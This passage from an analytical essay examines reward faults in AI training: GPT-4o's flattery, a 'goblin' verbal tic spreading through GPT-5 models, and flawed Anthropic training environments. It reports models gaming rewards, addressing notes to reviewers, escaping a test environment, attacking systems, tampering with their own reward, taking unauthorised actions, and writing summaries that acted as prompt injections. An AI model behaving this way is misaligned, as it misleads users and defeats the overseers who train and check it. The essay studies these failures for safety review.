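- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The promise to act on testers' impressions addresses the decision that went wrong, but it doesn't specify how strong an objection must be to block a launch, or who decides. If the managers who want to launch also weigh the testers' unease, they could again let good scores override it.

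Almost all the promised changes concern review. On the reward itself, OpenAI said in its shorter post that it was revising how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily. It did not commit in either post to removing thumbs-up data from training. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure, and users who have come to depend on a flattering chatbot might report high levels of it.

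### How goblins spread through the GPT-5 series

Another of OpenAI's reward faults did much less harm but lasted for months. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began using so many metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. A reward meant to encourage this style unintentionally gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures.

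OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The company did not find this especially alarming at the time.

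A larger rise followed with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI compared personalities and found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

The company used Codex, its coding agent, to find the cause by comparing training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2 percent of the datasets examined, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

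The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, so it did not explain the remaining third of the mentions. OpenAI therefore tracked the habit during training, with and without those instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, which suggests that the style had carried over from one setting to the other.

The goblins thus involved both faults. In the Nerdy setting, the reward was wrong because it gave extra points for creatures. That reward did not apply elsewhere, so the creatures' appearance in other settings looks like misgeneralisation. The habit then spread further because OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given responses. Some of those answers contained goblins, so later training taught the habit without any reward for it.

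That reuse helps to explain why GPT-5.5 had the habit even though it never had a Nerdy option. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone identified the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and investigators found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics as well.

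OpenAI's employees noticed the creatures as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to suppress them, but it did not work everywhere. TidBITS's *ChatGPT's Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI's Fixes* (2026) describes a long conversation about a presentation, during which ChatGPT brought up several creatures, including a "spreadsheet goblin" and a "filesystem goblin". This is one person's experience and doesn't show how often the instruction fails, but it fits the general weakness of repairing a model with instructions, which leave the learned habit in place.

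It is hard to say which review gate should have caught the fault. One goblin in a sample of training answers looks harmless, even charming, and no test score fell. Reviewers could have compared the words in high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same prompts, roughly as Codex did later. Software can easily make this comparison for every reward term, so people need to check only the words that stand out.

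The November check detected the habit, but developers did not fix it until March. Waiting was reasonable for a verbal tic, given what they knew. The delay did harm because developers were preparing a new model in the meantime, and its training data included the old model's answers. In such cases, developers have to remove the faulty reward and also find the data it shaped. The search was easy in this case because they could look for the word "goblin". A tendency to sound too certain could spread the same way, but searching for particular words would not find it.

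### Anthropic's faulty training environments

Some disclosed errors lie in the grading software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes problems in the company's training environments, which each combine a task with the software that runs and scores it. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before these habits developed and changed the environments that had led to them.

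Here reviewers noticed a fault in samples from training and repaired it before release, which took three days. The honesty reward is also an example of an auxiliary term that measured the wrong thing. A caveat is often a sign of honesty, but adding one is much easier than working out where an answer might be wrong.

Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally included the model's chain of thought in the inputs to the reward function, and traced the error to several software misconfigurations. Developers try to avoid this because a model whose reasoning is scored may learn to hide what it is doing, which would weaken any later review that relies on reading that reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the error affected around 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos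 Preview, and estimates that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have revealed it.

Anthropic already had an automated system that reviewed environments before and during training, and people ruled on the ones it flagged. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software and required environments to meet a common specification. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and put them back only after repair.

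Human review was one of the weak points. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company does not explain why reviewers did this, but a long queue with many false alarms might well make them too ready to dismiss warnings. If so, adding more automatic checks would make the problem worse unless the checks also became more precise. Anthropic has since begun tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

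Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to incidents disclosed that summer, in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. To examine this, it trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much.

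The experiment is good evidence that faulty graders can cause serious misbehaviour well outside the tasks they grade. It is weaker evidence about what caused the incidents, because the researchers chose environments for their flaws, and such environments are a minority in ordinary training. Anthropic itself calls the connection a hypothesis and says that cheating in training is not the only cause. In the University of Surrey's *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions*, a commentator asks why companies were surprised that models exploited a reward system that had loopholes and was run tens of thousands of times, and calls for independent scrutiny of how companies train their models.

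### Which failures become public

In each case, the developer investigated its own mistake and decided how much to publish. OpenAI described its diagnosis of GPT-4o as an early assessment. The most direct test of its explanations for the flattery and the goblins would have been to repeat the original training without the suspected reward, but OpenAI reported no such test in either case. The goblin diagnosis has better support because OpenAI could at least compare scores for answers with and without the words.

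Outsiders can also learn little from public failures about how well review works, because they do not know how many errors reviewers caught. Suppose one developer makes 100 reward errors and catches 95 of them, while another makes five and catches none. Both end up with the same public record of five faulty releases, even though the first has much better reviewers and the second writes much better rewards.

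Developers rarely publish separate accounts of errors they catch before release. Anthropic discarded three days of training and mentioned this six months later, in a post prompted by other incidents. OpenAI has recently begun to publish more. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in September the company released a framework for disclosing misalignment, along with accounts of six incidents from the previous six months. OpenAI intends to publish such accounts quickly, whether or not it has explained or corrected the behaviour.

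One of the six concerned a model that OpenAI had not released. Models on long tasks often summarise their progress so they can resume later. In 27 cases during training, this model wrote summaries that acted as prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that a model will read. Reports like this reduce the bias towards faults that reached the public, but calculating a rate would also require the number of training runs examined and the number of errors left out.

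Faults that users notice and dislike are the most likely to become known. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed when models are trained on real use, because people trying to get work done will object, so each hack in effect produces a bug report. This is plausible for a coding assistant whose edits do not work, but much less plausible for flattery, which the people in GPT-4o's trial enjoyed, or for a security flaw that nobody notices.

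GPT-4o is an example. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March 2025 from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI did not publish its first explanation of the problem until the end of April, after an update had made ChatGPT's flattery so blatant that users were mocking it.
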